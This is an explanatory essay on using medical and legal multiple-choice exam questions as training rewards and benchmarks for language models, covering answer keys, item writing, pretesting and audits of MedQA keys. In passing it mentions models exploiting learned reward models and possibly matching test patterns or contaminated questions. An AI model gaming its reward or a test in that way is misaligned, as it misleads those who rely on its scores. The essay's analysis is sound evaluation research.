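# Multiple-choice exams as rewards and benchmarks in medicine and law: what they verify and what they leave out

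## What makes an answer checkable, and why are exam questions used as rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models. The model writes answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more likely. Developers first used the method on mathematics and programming, where such programs already existed. It drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned to work through problems at length largely from such rewards.

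Medicine and law have no ready-made program that can tell good advice from bad, but they do have exams. A multiple-choice exam item has a stem, which states the facts and asks a question, and a handful of options. The option that the exam writers count as correct is called the key. Comparing a model's chosen letter with the key takes one line of code, so researchers use exam items both to evaluate models and to train them.

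Medicine and law also have many questions on which competent practitioners with the same facts can reasonably disagree, such as whether to operate on a frail patient or settle a lawsuit. An exam question of this kind still has only one answer marked correct, and it is unclear what a model gets better at when it learns to choose that answer.

### Training against a check

For each question, the model writes several responses, say eight. It picks each word partly at random, so the responses differ. A program then extracts the final answer from each response and assigns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

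Then comes a comparison. In group-relative training, a widely used form of RLVR, what matters is how an answer did against the other answers to the same question. The KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, gives one version of the formula in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model that the team trained partly in this way. The "advantage" of answer $i$, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

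$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}}{\sigma_{-i}}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's own reward, and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all the *other* answers in the group.

Suppose three of the eight answers are right. For each right answer, the other seven have a mean reward of 2/7, so the top of the fraction is 5/7, or about +0.71. For each wrong answer, the other seven have a mean reward of 3/7, so the top is −3/7, or about −0.43. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to produce the texts with positive numbers and slightly less likely to produce those with negative ones, and repeats this over thousands of questions. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

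The program checks only the final answer, so training makes both the answer and the reasoning before it more or less likely, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

If all eight answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the KMed team drops that group and samples other questions. The team had already removed every multiple-choice question that the starting model got right in all of ten tries or in none. The model therefore learns from questions it gets right only some of the time. Many of those will simply be hard, but some may have a second defensible option, so the selection could favour contested questions. Checking this would require experts to reread the questions.

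### From proof checkers to answer keys

Some ways of checking an answer are much better than others. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model found the proof by luck. A proof checker also needs no stored answer, so it works on theorems that nobody has proved before. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This is a weaker check, because code can pass and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test. But to pass a decent set of tests, code usually has to do most of what it is supposed to do.

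In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for telling right outputs from wrong ones. Testers face the oracle problem when they have no such procedure, or only one that is too slow or costly to use. The problem is severe for clinical and legal advice. A doctor sees how a patient fared under the chosen treatment, but not how the patient would have fared under another. Even the observed outcome is an unreliable guide to whether the decision was right, because some patients recover after bad decisions and others die after good ones. Most lawyers' readings of contracts never reach a court, and those that do may take years to get there and may then divide the judges. Developers could pay experts to grade every answer, but training produces a huge number of answers, and the experts would not always agree.

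Exam questions seem to offer a way around this problem. In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical licensing questions. They argue that multiple-choice data supply "abundant verifiable labels across many domains including medicine". Their reward is simple. The model gets −1 if its output breaks the required format, 0 if it chooses the wrong letter, and 1 if it chooses the right one.

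Using exam questions as rewards saves labour. The KMed team had about 15,500 suitable multiple-choice questions to train on, each with its answer attached. For open-ended consultations, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes as having "no single correct response", the team had to simulate the conversations, get a language model to write a rubric (a list of weighted grading criteria) for each, and get a model to grade the answers against it. Exam questions are also popular as benchmarks because they are easy to score. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical test sets, lists standardisation and easy marking among the main attractions of exam questions.

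Zhang and colleagues also note that a multiple-choice question has far fewer possible answers than a mathematics or coding task, and they thought it unclear in advance whether the benefits of RLVR would carry over. A random string of symbols almost never passes a proof checker, but a blind guess among four options is right one time in four, and a group of eight such guesses contains at least one correct answer nine times in ten. Even with ten options, more than half of such groups contain one. Training would reinforce that correct guess along with whatever reasoning came before it. Pure luck should largely average out over thousands of questions, but a shortcut that beats chance will not, and a short list of options leaves more room for shortcuts.

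### The exams

A few sources account for much of the work in the two fields.

- MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The English-language set has 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing, usually with four options each.
- MedMCQA comes from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. It covers a wider range of subjects than MedQA, basic sciences included, and models do worse on it, according to *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step medical reasoning.
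- MMLU-Pro is a general test across many academic subjects, with up to ten options per question. Its health part has 818 questions and its law part about 1,100.
- MedXpertQA is a deliberately harder medical set. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, started from 37,543 questions, including some from 17 US specialty board exams, and threw out those that people or models found easy. They kept 4,460. The text-only questions have ten options each.
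- The US bar exam is the test that law graduates in most states must pass before they can practise. In its long-standing form it includes 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The rest consists of essays and practical tasks, which offer no letter to match.

### Three meanings of "verifiable"

When a program gives an answer a reward of 1, it may have verified that the answer matches a stored key, that it is true, or that competent experts would accept it. In arithmetic, these normally coincide. The key for 17 × 24 is 408, the product is 408, and anyone who can multiply will accept only 408. A misprinted key would be wrong, but anyone who can multiply could see the mistake.

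One MedQA item that Zhang and colleagues print as a sample describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The options are five antibiotics and "None of the above". The key is E, nitrofurantoin, so an output matches if it gives that letter. Whether nitrofurantoin would work best for this woman depends on details missing from the stem, such as which bacterium she has and which drugs it resists. A panel of obstetricians would probably accept nitrofurantoin, though many would be as happy with an oral cephalosporin, which is not on the list. The three meanings are fairly close here, but they diverge on a question such as whether an elderly patient who keeps falling should stay on a blood thinner. An exam item on that question would still have one key, even though doctors disagree and no one can look up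 the answer.

In law, the right answer can also depend on the state. In Virginia, an injured person who was partly to blame for an accident generally recovers nothing. Under the rule that most states follow, the same person can often recover a reduced sum. If the answer key follows the majority rule, correct advice to a Virginia client is marked wrong. Even within a single state, lawyers argue about whether a driver behaved "reasonably".

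Technical writing tends to blur these meanings. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for instance, gives the "ground-truth answer" to a MedQA question as the letter of the correct option. That letter is the examiners' key, and it is also the true answer if they were right and the question had only one right answer.

Exam rewards in medicine and law could train clinical and legal judgment, somewhat as rewards from proof checkers train mathematical reasoning, if answers that match the key are nearly always right or are ones competent practitioners would accept. A rising score may show little more than that the model has adapted to the way examiners write tests if matching answers often fail that standard.

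Using a deterministic check removes reward-model error, as is commonly claimed for RLVR, but it does not remove errors in the answer key. The older approach gets its rewards from a second neural network, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. That network makes mistakes, and the model in training tends to find and exploit them. Zhang and colleagues define RLVR by the replacement of this learned reward model with a verification function. A comparison of two letters contains no learned preferences to exploit, but it only checks whether the output matches the key. If the key is wrong, the reward is wrong in the same direction every time the item comes up. In group-relative training, a wrong key pushes the model away from the answers that an expert would have approved.

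Matching a model's answer to the key can also fail. On the *MedQA* leaderboard of Vals AI, a model-testing company that has since retired the benchmark, the model Command R+ has a score of 2.65%, while blind guessing would give about 25%. Vals AI notes that the model had trouble stating its letter in the required form, so the score probably reflects formatting more than medical knowledge. Matching is harder when the answer is a phrase, because one disease can have several names. The KMed team's reward for diagnoses first checks for an exact text match. If that fails, a language model decides whether the two diagnoses differ only in wording. Without letters to match, the reward again depends on a learned judge, which can make its own errors.

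### How close models are to the ceiling

Models have little room left to improve their agreement with the MedQA answer key. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score, from tests run in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched the key on 1,233 of the 1,273 test questions, or 96.86% (95% confidence interval 95.75% to 97.68%), and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched it on one fewer. The KMed team averaged ten runs per model and got 96.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.41% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.33% for Claude Opus 5.

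Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 60.2% on MedQA in 2022, according to *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in models of different sizes. Most of the improvement since then came by 2024, when OpenAI released o1. That model has the top score, 96.52%, on the last Vals AI table, from April 2026. Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because nearly all of them score above 95%.

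Differences of about a point between these models mean very little. GPT-5.4 scored 92.07% in *MedPRMBench* and 96.09% on the Vals AI table. This four-point difference evidently came from the testing set-up, and it is far larger than the gaps between the leading models.

The last 3% is harder to explain. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that may refer to a missing image, but dropping them raised the top score only to 96.91%, so missing images explain little of the gap. Wrong or disputable keys might explain some of it. The score may also be inflated, because MedQA has been public for years and models may have been trained on its questions, which the study did not measure. The other medical sets leave more room for improvement. The best score the KMed team reports on the text part of MedXpertQA is 71.27%, and *From Small to Large* finds that the best model on MedMCQA still scores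 below human experts.

Models can score almost perfectly on an exam and poorly on a task that looks similar. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four fast models that give a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. On the MedQA exam questions, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.99, which means roughly that it almost always gave a right option a higher probability than a wrong one. In emergency triage, where nurses assign each arriving patient one of five urgency levels, the best model chose the right level 56% of the time, compared with 85% for nurses.

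An AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 56% are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. But Freyer and colleagues measured plain MedQA accuracy for one of the four, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, at 89%. Slower models that write out their reasoning might narrow the gap in triage. Across 32 tasks, Yang and colleagues found that such models beat their faster counterparts by three to five percentage points on average. With an improvement of that size, most of the gap with the nurses would remain.

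## How does an exam item turn a contested judgment into one correct option?

Most exam questions in medicine and law are single-best-answer items, in which the candidate must pick the best option and the others may be partly right. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021), which helps run the US medical licensing exam, gives an example in its *Item-Writing Guide*. A 32-year-old man's limbs have grown weaker over four days, shortly after a cold. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often follows an infection. NBME grants that the other four options, including polio, are each somewhat likely. The item works because the five options can be ranked on a single scale from least to most likely, and experts "would all agree" on which is the most likely.

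The format therefore allows uncertainty about the patient, but it requires experts to agree on the best option. Writers and committees have to revise an item until experts would agree, and in doing so they remove much of what a practitioner would have to deal with.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, works in much the same way. Kane and Southwick (2019), both on NCBE's staff, credit an earlier edition of the NBME handbook with a large part in shaping NCBE's rules. Susan Case, who co-wrote that edition, directed testing at NCBE from 2001 to 2013.

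### Choosing what to ask

NBME's item writers work from a blueprint of what to test, which might call for six items on hypertension and four on one kind of heart failure. The writer decides on the correct answer first, then writes a patient case to fit it. NBME notes that someone assigned a diagnosis item on pneumonia already has the correct answer.

When a patient comes in with several complaints, the doctor has to decide which of them matters and what to ask about it. A lawyer has to work out which of a client's problems are legal ones. An exam candidate skips this step because the item's last sentence states the question.

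Exam bodies also steer item writers away from disputed topics. For items on vaccines and screening tests, NBME suggests concepts that do not depend on memorising "conflicting recommendations". Hill (2015), then the MBE's program director, describes a similar practice for the bar exam in *MBE Test Development*. If a committee finds the law in a draft too nuanced for a test of minimum competence, it rewrites or retires the draft. These rules make sense for a licensing exam, but they also make it unlikely that a question on which national bodies disagree, such as when to begin screening for a particular cancer, will appear on the test.

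### Settling the facts

NBME wants the stem to contain every relevant fact. Writers may borrow ideas from real patients but should not follow a real case closely, because real cases often have unusual features that confuse candidates. Patients in stems should tell the truth. If a man's account of his drinking doesn't add up, the writer should state that it is contradictory rather than leave the candidate to judge whether he is lying. Bar exam drafters include even less detail. Timothy Davis, a law professor who chairs the contracts committee, writes in The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams* (2019) that a drafter should use only the people and facts needed to support the correct answer and make the wrong options plausible.

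Candidates still have to pick out the relevant facts, and even a little of this sorting can make an item harder for weaker candidates. NBME reports results for three versions of a licensing-exam item about a kidney disease in children. When the item asked directly about the disease, 90% of the weakest fifth of candidates chose the keyed answer. With a short description of a sick child the figure was 82%, and with a longer description it was 66%. Among the strongest fifth, it was 98% or 99% for all three versions. Even the longer description was only a few lines, whereas a hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, contain contradictory entries and lack a crucial test result because nobody ordered the test.

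Exam items present patients' wishes as settled facts. One NBME sample concerns an 83-year-old woman with dementia and failing kidneys. She has refused dialysis, and her written directive rules it out, but her niece wants her to have it. The candidate only has to choose the best thing to say to the niece. The case would be much harder without the directive, or with two relatives who remembered her wishes differently.

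Bar exams also have to account for differences in state law. NCBE's general instruction, reproduced in H2O's *Notes & Questions (Sample MBE Question)*, is to answer by "generally accepted fundamental legal principles" unless the question notes otherwise. Where that is not enough, the drafter specifies the law in the stem. In NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a question about a break-in is set in a jurisdiction that "defines crimes as at common law". Another, about land ownership, sets the period for gaining title by occupation at ten years and adds that no other statutes apply. A practising lawyer would have to look up these rules and might find that the local courts had not settled them.

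### Writing the options and agreeing the key

A medical item has three to seven distractors, or wrong options. They should tempt people who don't know the answer, and all the options should be of the same kind, such as drugs or diagnoses. Matching the options makes them easier to compare but narrows the decision. A candidate choosing among five drugs can't order another test first or ask the patient which side effects would bother her most.

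NBME lets writers offer waiting as an answer, listed as "Observation" or "No pharmacotherapy". In one of its sample items, about a healthy 75-year-old woman's cholesterol, the correct answer is to change nothing. But a doctor who asks a patient to come back tomorrow usually hopes to learn something by then, and a single item ends before the patient returns. NBME also uses sets of two or three linked questions in which the case develops, but it develops the same way whatever the candidate chose, so waiting never changes what happens next.

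Davis explains that the key to a bar exam item, the option scored as correct, must be "the unequivocal correct answer". Agreeing on it takes several rounds. The drafter must cite a rule, case or other authority for each item. An editor, who is also a lawyer, checks that the key is correct and that no distractor could also pass as correct. Two outside experts, a practitioner and a professor, check again. Then the whole committee for the subject, usually five to seven people, discusses the item. If editing can't resolve a concern, a member revises the item or the committee retires it. The process can take up to three years.

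Perhaps ten specialists have accepted the key by the time an item is finished, but they can revise the facts as they review it, so their agreement is not a set of independent votes on the same facts. If a committee disagrees about whether a contract is enforceable, adding one sentence to the stem may be enough to get everyone to agree. The candidate sees only the revised version, which doesn't show that the committee ever disagreed.

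### Pretesting and the questions it removes

New items are then tried on real candidates. Each MBE has 200 questions, 25 of which are unscored pretest items that candidates can't tell from the rest. NCBE checks how many candidates chose the key and whether those who chose it also did well on the exam as a whole. According to Kane and Southwick, the staff also look at how the highest scorers answered and how each distractor performed.

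NBME illustrates these statistics with example items. The table shows how the top 25% of candidates answered four of them.

| Item | Chose the key | Chose the most popular distractor | NBME's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 91% | The key is almost certainly wrong |
| 2 | 90% | 3% | Sound |
| 3 | 50% | 44% | There may be a second correct answer; an expert should check |
| 5 | 40% | 43% | There are probably two correct answers; do not score it before review |

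Items 3 and 5 show what a real professional disagreement might look like on an exam, with well-prepared people split between two options. Examiners see this split as a sign of a faulty item. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a short guide in a journal for medical educators, advises teachers to find out why a distractor does nearly as well as the key and then revise the answer choices. If they replace the distractor with a weaker one, the item will perform well but no longer reflect the unresolved dispute.

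Review and pretesting create a selection effect. Suppose that drafters wrote 100 items on decisions doctors really face, and that specialists would divide on 40 of them. Review and pretesting remove 36 of those 40, along with 4 of the other 60. The finished exam has 60 items, and specialists would divide on only 4 of them, or about 7%. Anyone who measured agreement on that exam would find it very high, but would learn almost nothing about the original 100 decisions, of which specialists agreed on only 60. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from the procedure.

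Some contested items may still get through this filter, because NBME allows an item like number 3 to stand if an expert confirms that the key is the only right answer. Pretesting measures the views of candidates, not of experienced practitioners, so if every medical school teaches one side of a dispute, candidates will agree and the item will pass. The check is also partly circular, because the "strong" candidates are those who matched the keys on the other items.

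Nor do all the items that researchers use to train and test models come with this history. It is unclear how many MedQA questions went through pretesting. With MedXpertQA, part of the selection ran the other way. Zuo and colleagues wanted hard questions, so they used records of how people had answered and favoured items on which those answers strayed from the key. Their measure was the Brier score,

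$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of options, $y_i$ is 1 for the key and 0 for every other option, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$. If everyone chooses the key, the score is 0. If 60% choose the key and the rest split 30/10 between two other options, it is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.09. A high score can mean that a question is hard, that its key is wrong or that its answer is in dispute, and the formula can't tell these apart. Licensed physicians reviewed the questions afterwards, corrected most of those they flagged and removed 223. Even so, contested items may be more common in this set than in an ordinary licensing exam. How often experts do reject the keys of medical test sets is a matter of measurement, which the next section takes up.

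### A bladder infection in pregnancy

A question's stem can settle much of the judgment, as in the MedQA item that Zhang and colleagues print about a pregnant woman with burning on urination. The options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin and "None of the above".

A candidate can reach the key, nitrofurantoin, by elimination. Doxycycline can harm a fetus's teeth and bones. Doctors generally avoid ciprofloxacin in pregnancy because of worries about cartilage growth. They mostly keep ceftriaxone, an injection, for more serious infections, such as those that have reached the kidneys. The woman's normal temperature and lack of tenderness over her kidneys point away from a kidney infection. Ampicillin is safe for the fetus, but many of the bacteria that cause bladder infections now resist it. That leaves nitrofurantoin, which concentrates in the urine. At 22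 weeks the woman is past the first trimester, when some guidance urges caution with the drug, and well short of her due date, when it can damage a newborn's red blood cells.

So nearly every detail in the stem helps to rule something out. Several facts that are not there could change the choice:

- The stem gives no urine test. Burning can also come from a sexually transmitted infection, which needs other drugs.
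- A culture might grow *Proteus*, a bacterium that nitrofurantoin does not kill, or group B streptococcus, against which ampicillin works well.
- The woman might be allergic to nitrofurantoin or have poor kidney function. She might also have G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which the drug can destroy red blood cells.
- At 38 weeks instead of 22, many doctors would choose something else.
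- National guidance varies. French recommendations, for example, have put fosfomycin first for bladder infections in pregnancy, partly because a single dose is enough.

The item also omits the woman's preferences. She has tried water and cranberry extract, so she may have hoped to avoid antibiotics, or she may just want the shortest course. The answer choices don't include waiting either, but that matters little here because an untreated infection can spread to the kidneys, and few doctors would advise a pregnant woman with these symptoms to wait.

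The last option, "None of the above," causes a different problem. NBME warns against using it wherever judgment is involved, because candidates must then compare the intended answer with everything not listed. A doctor trained to give fosfomycin first would not find it on the list and would have a good reason to choose "None of the above." Zhang and colleagues used the version of MedQA with this extra option because it is harder than the common four-option version. Their reward gives that doctor's answer a 0, the same score as doxycycline.

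Despite these gaps, the keyed answer is still a good one. Most of the missing facts are uncommon, and a doctor who knew only what the stem contains would be right to prescribe nitrofurantoin.

### A rise in the price of steel

One of NCBE's sample contracts questions is closer to a real dispute. A builder agrees to put up a company's headquarters for a fixed $100 million, including $6 million for structural steel. A tornado then shuts down the plant of the country's biggest steel supplier, and steel prices rise 20%. The two sides agree orally to raise the contract price to $101 million. The builder finishes on time, but the company pays only $100 million. The examinee must decide whether the builder is likely to win if it sues for the other $1 million.

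Two of the four options are no and two are yes, each with a reason attached:

- (A) No, because nobody put the change in a signed writing.
- (B) No, because there was no consideration for the change.
- (C) Yes, because there was consideration.
- (D) Yes, because the change was fair in view of the unexpected rise in price.

Consideration is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. The builder already owed the company a building and promised nothing new for the extra money, so C is wrong. Under the traditional rule, B would be right, because a promise to pay more for work already owed does not bind. Hill gives the key as D, which follows a newer exception adopted by the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law. Under that exception, a change to a contract that both sides are still performing can bind without consideration if it is fair in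 light of events they did not anticipate.

This item has one correct option largely because examinees must apply generally accepted principles. Not every state has adopted the exception in the same form. A New York statute, for instance, removes the need for consideration when the change is in a signed writing, but the change here was oral. A New York lawyer might reasonably tell the builder that B is the better prediction.

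A lawyer would also ask to see the contract, because large building contracts usually require written change orders, and such a clause would help the company. If the contract set a schedule that could not be completed within a year, the law might require a signed writing, which would strengthen A. A threat by the builder to walk off the site would matter too, since courts are wary of changes made under pressure. The lawyer might question whether the price rise was really unexpected. The extra steel cost $1.2 million, or 1.2% of the whole contract, and a fixed price normally leaves that sort of risk with the builder. Two competent lawyers would argue about whether "fair" and "unanticipated" apply here, but D is worded as if both were settled.

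The question is only whether the builder would win, so it also leaves out what the client wants. The builder may hope for more work from this company, or may prefer $600,000 now to a lawsuit over $1 million.

NCBE treats disagreement differently in the essay part of the bar exam. Its *Instructions for taking MEE* (2023) tell candidates that the value of an answer "depends not as much upon your conclusions" as upon how well they identify the issues, state the law and reason from it. A well-argued essay for B could therefore earn a good mark, even though choosing B on the multiple-choice version earns nothing.

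### The arithmetic of a single key

Suppose 60% of experts would choose A, 30% B and 10% C. If the examiners make A the correct answer, A gets full credit and B and C get none. A question on which 98% of experts favour A is scored the same way, so nobody can tell from the answer key how much the experts disagreed.

If one model always answers A and another answers A, B and C in the same proportions as the experts, the first scores 1.00 against the key and the second scores 0.60.

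The result is similar if the key is replaced with the answer of one expert drawn at random for each question. Always answering A matches that expert 60% of the time, for a score of 0.60. Answering in proportion scores

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

If experts choose option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model chooses it with probability $q_i$, the expected score is $\sum_i q_i p_i$. This is a weighted average of the $p_i$, so it is highest when the model always gives the most popular answer. Any reward for matching a single answer therefore favours a model that hides the disagreement among experts. With a 40/35/25 split, for example, the model scores best by always giving an answer that 60% of experts did not choose.

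Group-relative training, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question, would gradually push a model in this direction. If a model starts out choosing A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, about five of its eight attempts will be A. The KMed formula compares each attempt with the mean of the other seven. Before division by the standard deviation, each A gets an advantage of 1 − 4/7, or about +0.43, and each B or C gets 0 − 5/7, or about −0.71. Training keeps making A more likely until all eight attempts agree and every advantage is zero.

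A model can still mention the disagreement. The score depends only on the final letter, so the model can write that many doctors would choose B and still answer A, but it gets no credit for adding this. Choosing the most widely supported option is often reasonable, because a doctor can't split a prescription between drugs in proportion to expert support. The harm comes when a patient or client hears one confident answer and never learns that a large minority of experts would have advised something else. A later section describes scoring methods that preserve the proportion of experts who chose each option.

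### Questions that do have one right answer

The 60/30/10 example assumes that all three groups of experts have a defensible view. Sometimes the other 40% are wrong, and then recording 100/0/0 is correct. Many questions in medicine and law are of this kind. Doxycycline is a bad choice for the pregnant woman, whatever her preferences. In another of NCBE's sample questions, a customer sues a retailer in a state court in the retailer's home state, and the retailer tries to move the case to federal court because the two sides are from different states. Federal law does not allow this when the defendant is sued in its home state. The section on bar exams covers how much of law is this clear-cut.

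Exams deliberately choose questions whose answers are not in dispute. NBME asks for questions about common or potentially catastrophic problems, and about areas where people often reason badly. The Bar Examiner's *Testing Basics* describes a pass as evidence of the minimum knowledge and skill needed to start practising, not as a guarantee of competence in every situation. Leaving out disputed questions is a strength for that purpose, because it would be unfair to refuse someone a licence for siding with a respectable minority.

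The format can even handle some disagreements, provided they are well known. In one real property question that Hill prints, a brother and sister own land together on terms that give everything to the survivor. The sister mortgages her share, and then the brother dies. The correct option is that ownership depends on which of two theories of mortgages the state follows. NCBE's newer NextGen exam also has questions with more than one correct answer, according to NCBE's *About the Multiple-Choice Questions*. In both cases, though, the examiners have agreed in advance on what a good candidate should answer.

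A model that learns from exam items not to give doxycycline to pregnant women has learned something useful. But the exam can't show how many decisions in a clinic or law office are that clear, because its writers deliberately choose clear ones. A licensing board doesn't need that figure, but a developer who trains a model on the same items and expects better advice on disputed cases needs other evidence that the training improves that advice.

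## How often do qualified experts reject the keyed answer?

When Google had US doctors check every question in the MedQA test set, panels of three unanimously rejected the keyed answer on about 3% of them. Counting other faults raises the share of doubtful questions to about 7%, and accepting a majority vote raises it to as much as 21%. Figures from other audits range from under 1% to nearly 50%, mainly because the audits chose different questions and gave their reviewers different tasks.

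### Google's check of MedQA

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the Med-Gemini family of medical models, describes this check. Eighteen primary care physicians took part, and at least three independently answered each question. Each doctor first saw the question and its four options without the key, and could choose one option, several or none. The doctor also noted whether the question referred to anything missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it would change the answer. Only after these steps could the doctor see the key and either revise the answer or keep it. Doctors took a little over four minutes per question on average. They were neither told to look things up nor prevented from doing so.

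The team looked for questions that referred to missing information, had a wrong key, or were ambiguous. It inferred that the key was wrong when a doctor's final answer still left it out, and counted a question as ambiguous when a doctor's final answer included more than one option.

Under unanimous voting, 3.8% of the questions had missing information, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% were ambiguous. That makes 7.4%, or about 94 of the 1,273 questions. Under majority voting the total rises to as much as 20.9%, or about 266 questions.

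The panels in these votes were simulated. For each question, a computer drew three ratings at random from those of the three doctors who had answered, and repeated this 1,000 times. The same rating could be drawn more than once, so one doctor could fill two or all three places on a panel. If only one of the three doctors objected to a question, the objection would still win a majority in 7 of the 27 possible draws. The 20.9% therefore partly reflects questions that only one doctor doubted.

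The doctors also disagreed with each other. Before they saw the key, their answers overlapped by only about 50% on average, and afterwards by about 75%.

Ordinary gaps in knowledge could produce an overlap of 50% even if no key in MedQA were contested. If each doctor picked the key 68% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other three options at random, two doctors would agree about half the time. A primary care doctor answering questions from every specialty, mostly from memory, might well score no higher than 68%.

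The rise to 75% is harder to interpret. Some doctors presumably realised their mistake when they saw the key. Others may have deferred to it, since it is easy to find reasons for an answer once you know it is official. To the extent that they did, the 2.9% is too low.

Unanimous voting works well for finding broken questions but poorly for contested ones. If two doctors accept the key and a third firmly prefers another option, most panels will not flag the question, even though this is a typical professional disagreement. The "ambiguous" label doesn't cover such cases either, because it requires each doctor to think that two options are right, and in a dispute each doctor may be sure of a different one.

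The doctors' individual answers suggest that more than 0.7% of questions are ambiguous. After the team removed questions with missing information or wrong keys, doctors who had seen the key chose an average of 1.119 options per question. If hardly anyone chose three, about one answer in nine included a second option. However, the doctors rarely agreed on which questions had a second acceptable option.

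### Models match keys that doctors doubt

Removing the doubtful questions raised Med-Gemini's score only slightly, from 91.1% to 91.8% under unanimous voting and to 92.9% under majority voting. The 92.9% score implies that the model matched the key on about 84% of the questions that the majority vote removed.

The leading models of 2026 match the key on even more of the doubtful questions. In the tests by Freyer and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of the 1,273 questions. Even if all 40 were doubtful questions, the model matched the key on at least 54 of the roughly 94 that the unanimous votes removed, and on at least 226 (85%) of the larger group of 266.

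There are at least three possible reasons. The doctors may have been wrong, and the models may draw on more medical knowledge than a generalist can in four minutes. The missing information may also matter less than it seems, because the rest of the stem often makes the answer clear. Or the models may have learned which answers exam writers tend to choose, or been trained on these very questions. Med-Gemini's developers trained it on MedQA's separate training questions, and kept the model's written reasoning for that training only when it reached the keyed answer.

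A model that relied only on sound medicine should miss most of the 37 or so questions with probably wrong keys, so matching many of those keys would suggest that it had learned patterns in the test. GPT-6.1 Sol's total score doesn't show whether the model matched many of them, since its 40 misses could include all 37.

### Questions chosen because GPT-4 failed

Med-Gemini tended to miss questions on which the doctors disagreed. Before they saw the key, the doctors' answers overlapped by 36% on the questions it missed and by 50% on those it got right. Anyone who collects questions that a model misses will therefore also collect questions on which doctors disagree.

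Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built such a collection, *FindTheFlaws*, to study how well people and models can spot known errors in worked answers. One part has 319 five-option MedQA questions. GPT-4 had missed the key on 255 and matched it on 64. The team chose this mix so that GPT-4 would score no better than chance.

Two clinicians answered each question. The first, a medical resident who had passed a British postgraduate exam, answered all 319 and matched the key on 52.0%. The second came from a pool of nine, mostly UK general practitioners, who individually matched the key on 50.7% to 58.8% of their questions. These clinicians had far more time than the doctors in Google's study. They could search online, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither clinician matched the key on 97 questions (30%).

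These rates are a poor guide to MedQA as a whole. An invented example shows how much the selection of questions could change the result. Suppose clinicians match the key on 90% of the questions that GPT-4 gets right and 44% of those it misses. In a sample where GPT-4 missed 80% of the questions, they would match the key on about 53%. If GPT-4 missed only 15% of the questions in the full dataset, they would match the key on about 83% of that dataset. Reweighting the two groups wouldn't fully correct for the selection, because the team also dropped questions whose answers appeared on the first page of a Google search.

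The clinicians had also read GPT-4's long answer, which was usually wrong according to the key, and it seems to have swayed at least one of them. They reviewed the first 149 questions without knowing that the sample was unusual, and then the team told them that the model did badly on this set. On the remaining 170 questions, the first clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians' rates hardly changed. The two batches contained different questions, so the warning may not explain the whole shift, but clinicians probably rejected the key in some cases because they found GPT-4's wrong answer persuasive.

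Recchia and colleagues give three possible explanations for the 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the keyed answer. The questions may have been hard and both clinicians wrong, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations because the clinicians never saw the key. Doctors who see the keyed answer will often admit a mistake, and will usually say if they were trained to a different standard.

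One member of the pool, a surgical resident, had passed all the US licensing exams. If national differences explained most of the disagreement, this resident should have matched the key more often than the others. The resident matched it on 57.1% of 35 questions, the same rate as a doctor who was still completing the UK licensing process. This is weak evidence against the national explanation, because a rate based on only 35 questions can easily be off by eight points or more by chance.

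The team marked the 97 questions as unreliable and reported its results on the other 222. A question was kept if at least one of the two clinicians chose the keyed answer, so some contested questions probably remain.

### Smaller reviews

In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) also selected hard questions. From eight medical test sets, including MedQA, they kept questions that fewer than half of the models they tested got right. Four medical students in their clinical years then reviewed the questions. They discussed any question that one of them flagged, and removed it if at least two agreed that the concern was valid. They removed 21 questions: five for wrong answers, five for too little clinical context and eleven for clinical irrelevance. The final benchmark has 862 questions.

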